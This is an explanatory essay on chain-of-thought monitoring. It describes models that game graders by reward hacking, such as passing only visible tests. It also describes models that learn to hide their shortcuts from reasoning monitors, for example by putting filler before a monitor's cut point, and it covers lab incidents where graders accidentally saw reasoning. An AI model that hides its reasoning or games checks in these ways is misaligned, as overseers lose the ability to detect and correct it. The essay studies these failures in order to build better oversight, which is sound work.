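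How much the model loses by leaving out the description depends on the task. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that such training mostly changes a model's tendency to write down thoughts it could do without. It probably does less to help the model manage without the thoughts it needs to write down. Returning a stored answer takes little reasoning, so the model can leave out the explanation and still do it. A complicated hack may require pages of planning, so a trace without any planning is better evidence that the model hasn't attempted one.

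### What a quiet trace is worth

Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model. The grader sees both copies' solutions but reads only the second copy's reasoning. Each copy does 1,000 tasks and takes a shortcut on 200 of them. Neither mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken. The shares of silent shortcuts match those at the start and end of Google's run, and the other figures are invented.

| | Grader sees solutions only | Grader also sees reasoning |
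|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 200 | 200 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the trace | 178 | 127 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 22 | 73 |
| All traces that mention no shortcut | 822 | 873 |
| Chance of a shortcut behind such a trace | 2.7% | 8.4% |

The second copy mentions 29% fewer shortcuts, so a developer who counts mentions will think it more honest, although it cheats just as often. A reader who judges its quiet traces by the first copy's will underestimate by a factor of three the risk that one involves a shortcut. If the second copy never mentioned its shortcuts, all 1,000 traces would be quiet. The chance that any one of them involved a shortcut would be 20%, the same as without reading it, so the traces would be as uninformative as Maya's unvarying "Done".

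The developer could find the difference by testing solutions whose traces mention no shortcut. In a sample of 100, she should expect about three shortcuts from the first copy and eight from the second. OpenAI had a similar problem interpreting one of its tests, in which o3 almost stopped mentioning oversight. The model's motives could have changed, or only what it wrote.

### Earlier and later experiments

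Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had shown the danger experimentally in March 2025 by adding a penalty to a model's reward based on a monitor of its reasoning. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports their finding that such a penalty can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than the cheating itself. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that the penalty can also improve task performance and suppress some unwanted behaviour. But a developer who uses a monitor for the penalty can't also use it to find out how much of the behaviour remains.

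Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows that a model can score well without writing programs that work. They trained a small Llama model on short programming problems and rewarded it for passing the one test it could see for each problem. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked in general. When the model cheated, it usually wrote a program that gave the right answer only for the visible test.

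Two of their monitors penalised the model for settling on its answer early, since this kind of cheat needs little thought. The simpler monitor cut the trace off after a quarter of its length, had a copy of the model answer four times from that point, and checked how often those answers matched the final one. The other monitor did this at five points in the trace. In tests on an earlier run, each monitor ranked a random cheating solution as more suspicious than a random non-cheating one about three quarters of the time.

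The researchers trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed. This table shows the share of final solutions that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, with runs ordered by how much the model cheated.

| Monitor | Least cheating | Middle run | Most cheating | Median suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | 9% | 13% | 93% | 0 in every run |
| Five cuts | 16% | 88% | 94% | 0 in every run |

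The median score was perfect in all six runs. In the runs with the most cheating, the model had learned to begin its trace with generic planning and filler and to leave the cheat until after the cut. The one-cut monitor's mean suspicion score was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

A third monitor, a probe of the model's internal activity, failed for a different reason. The researchers had tested it at the end of the model's program, but during training the software read it after adding an exchange in which someone asks "Did you respond truthfully?" and the model answers "Yes". The suspicion score at that position was practically zero from the first recorded step, and the model ended up cheating on at least 95% of problems in all three runs. A low score after the added exchange was no evidence of honest work, although it had been some evidence at the end of the program.

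In the one run without a monitor that Zhou and Tao report, the model cheated on 98% of problems. The penalties may sometimes help, since three runs had little cheating, but heavy cheating could have developed in those runs if training had continued. The experiment used one small model and a cheat that was available from the start of the trace, so its rates are weak evidence about larger systems. It does show that runs with the same score can involve very different behaviour, and that only testing the behaviour can reveal the difference.

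### Catching the mistake before training

Other companies have made mistakes like Google's. OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders could read the reasoning of models in training, ran it on past training, and found that some graders had been able to. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training, and the company concluded that the mistake probably had little effect.

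The reviewer mostly agrees but describes a change that OpenAI's measurements could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked only those attempts down. The model could have learned to stop mentioning it without any change in the overall measure. The reviewer guesses that there is perhaps a 3% chance that training suppressed something like this. Whether or not it did, an average score can hide such a change, because the rare admissions that a safety researcher would most like to read contribute almost nothing to it.

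Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same technical error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have found it by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. At a rate of 8%, the chance of seeing at least one faulty example is

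1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰

or about 99.98%. But a separate error in Opus 4.6 had affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. A sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one.

Redwood Research also proposes a test that software can run at scale. The test changes only the model's reasoning and runs the grader again. If the grader can't see the reasoning, the score shouldn't change beyond its normal random variation. This would expose an error like Google's before it influenced a model, provided the developer tested every grader and the change was one that would affect the score if the grader could see it.

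### Whether to leave the reasoning alone

Dragan and Popa use the accidental run to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Without that penalty, training is less likely to teach a model to leave out mentions of shortcuts, so developers can use the reasoning to find and repair faulty tasks. They can still penalise shortcuts they detect in the solution.

This policy protects the trace only from direct pressure. Training on outputs can also change how a model reasons, because the model may not clearly separate its reasoning from its outputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this effect has done more than the accidental grading to make Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning. The effect isn't inevitable, since mentions of hacking didn't fall in Google's comparison run, where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account.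 But the reviewer of OpenAI's mistake is right to warn against focusing only on direct penalties.

Models' limited control over their own reasoning is also becoming a weaker source of reassurance. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argues that this limit makes monitoring more dependable, but GPT-6 Astra has since become much better at following instructions about its reasoning. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at it, but nobody knew because the relevant test didn't exist when the model came out.

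A company that leaves reasoning unpenalised gives up whatever improvement in behaviour the penalty would have brought. *A Concrete Roadmap* mentions that companies might also face legal pressure not to leave incriminating traces visible. Unpolished text can put off customers too. Davey reports in *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude* that he asked the model how many eggs are in a dozen and got a summary of its thoughts that called the question "incredibly basic". He felt he could never show users something so unpredictable.

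Addressing Davey's complaint doesn't require penalizing the reasoning, because he was reading a summary and noted that the underlying text looked different. A company can make the summary more polite without changing how it trains the model to reason. The legal problem is harder, since lawyers may care about the original text.

Unreadable reasoning is the most serious drawback, because it defeats the purpose of leaving the trace alone. In one trace that OpenAI published, an experimental model considers whether someone will notice that it ran code against instructions, and writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A person can guess what that sentence means, but not what long passages like it mean. A penalty on obscure wording might keep traces readable, but *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* warns that penalising everything suspicious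 or incomprehensible could teach a model to hide its thoughts in innocent-looking text. Penalising particular topics could instead lead it to invent new words for them.

A penalty that targets only the form of the reasoning, such as mixing two languages, is less likely to train a model to hide shortcuts than a penalty on mentioning them. It could still have side effects, so a developer should first try it in a small run, on tasks where hidden tests reveal the shortcuts. If the traces fail to mention a growing share of shortcuts, as happened in Google's run, they have become easier to read but less useful as evidence.
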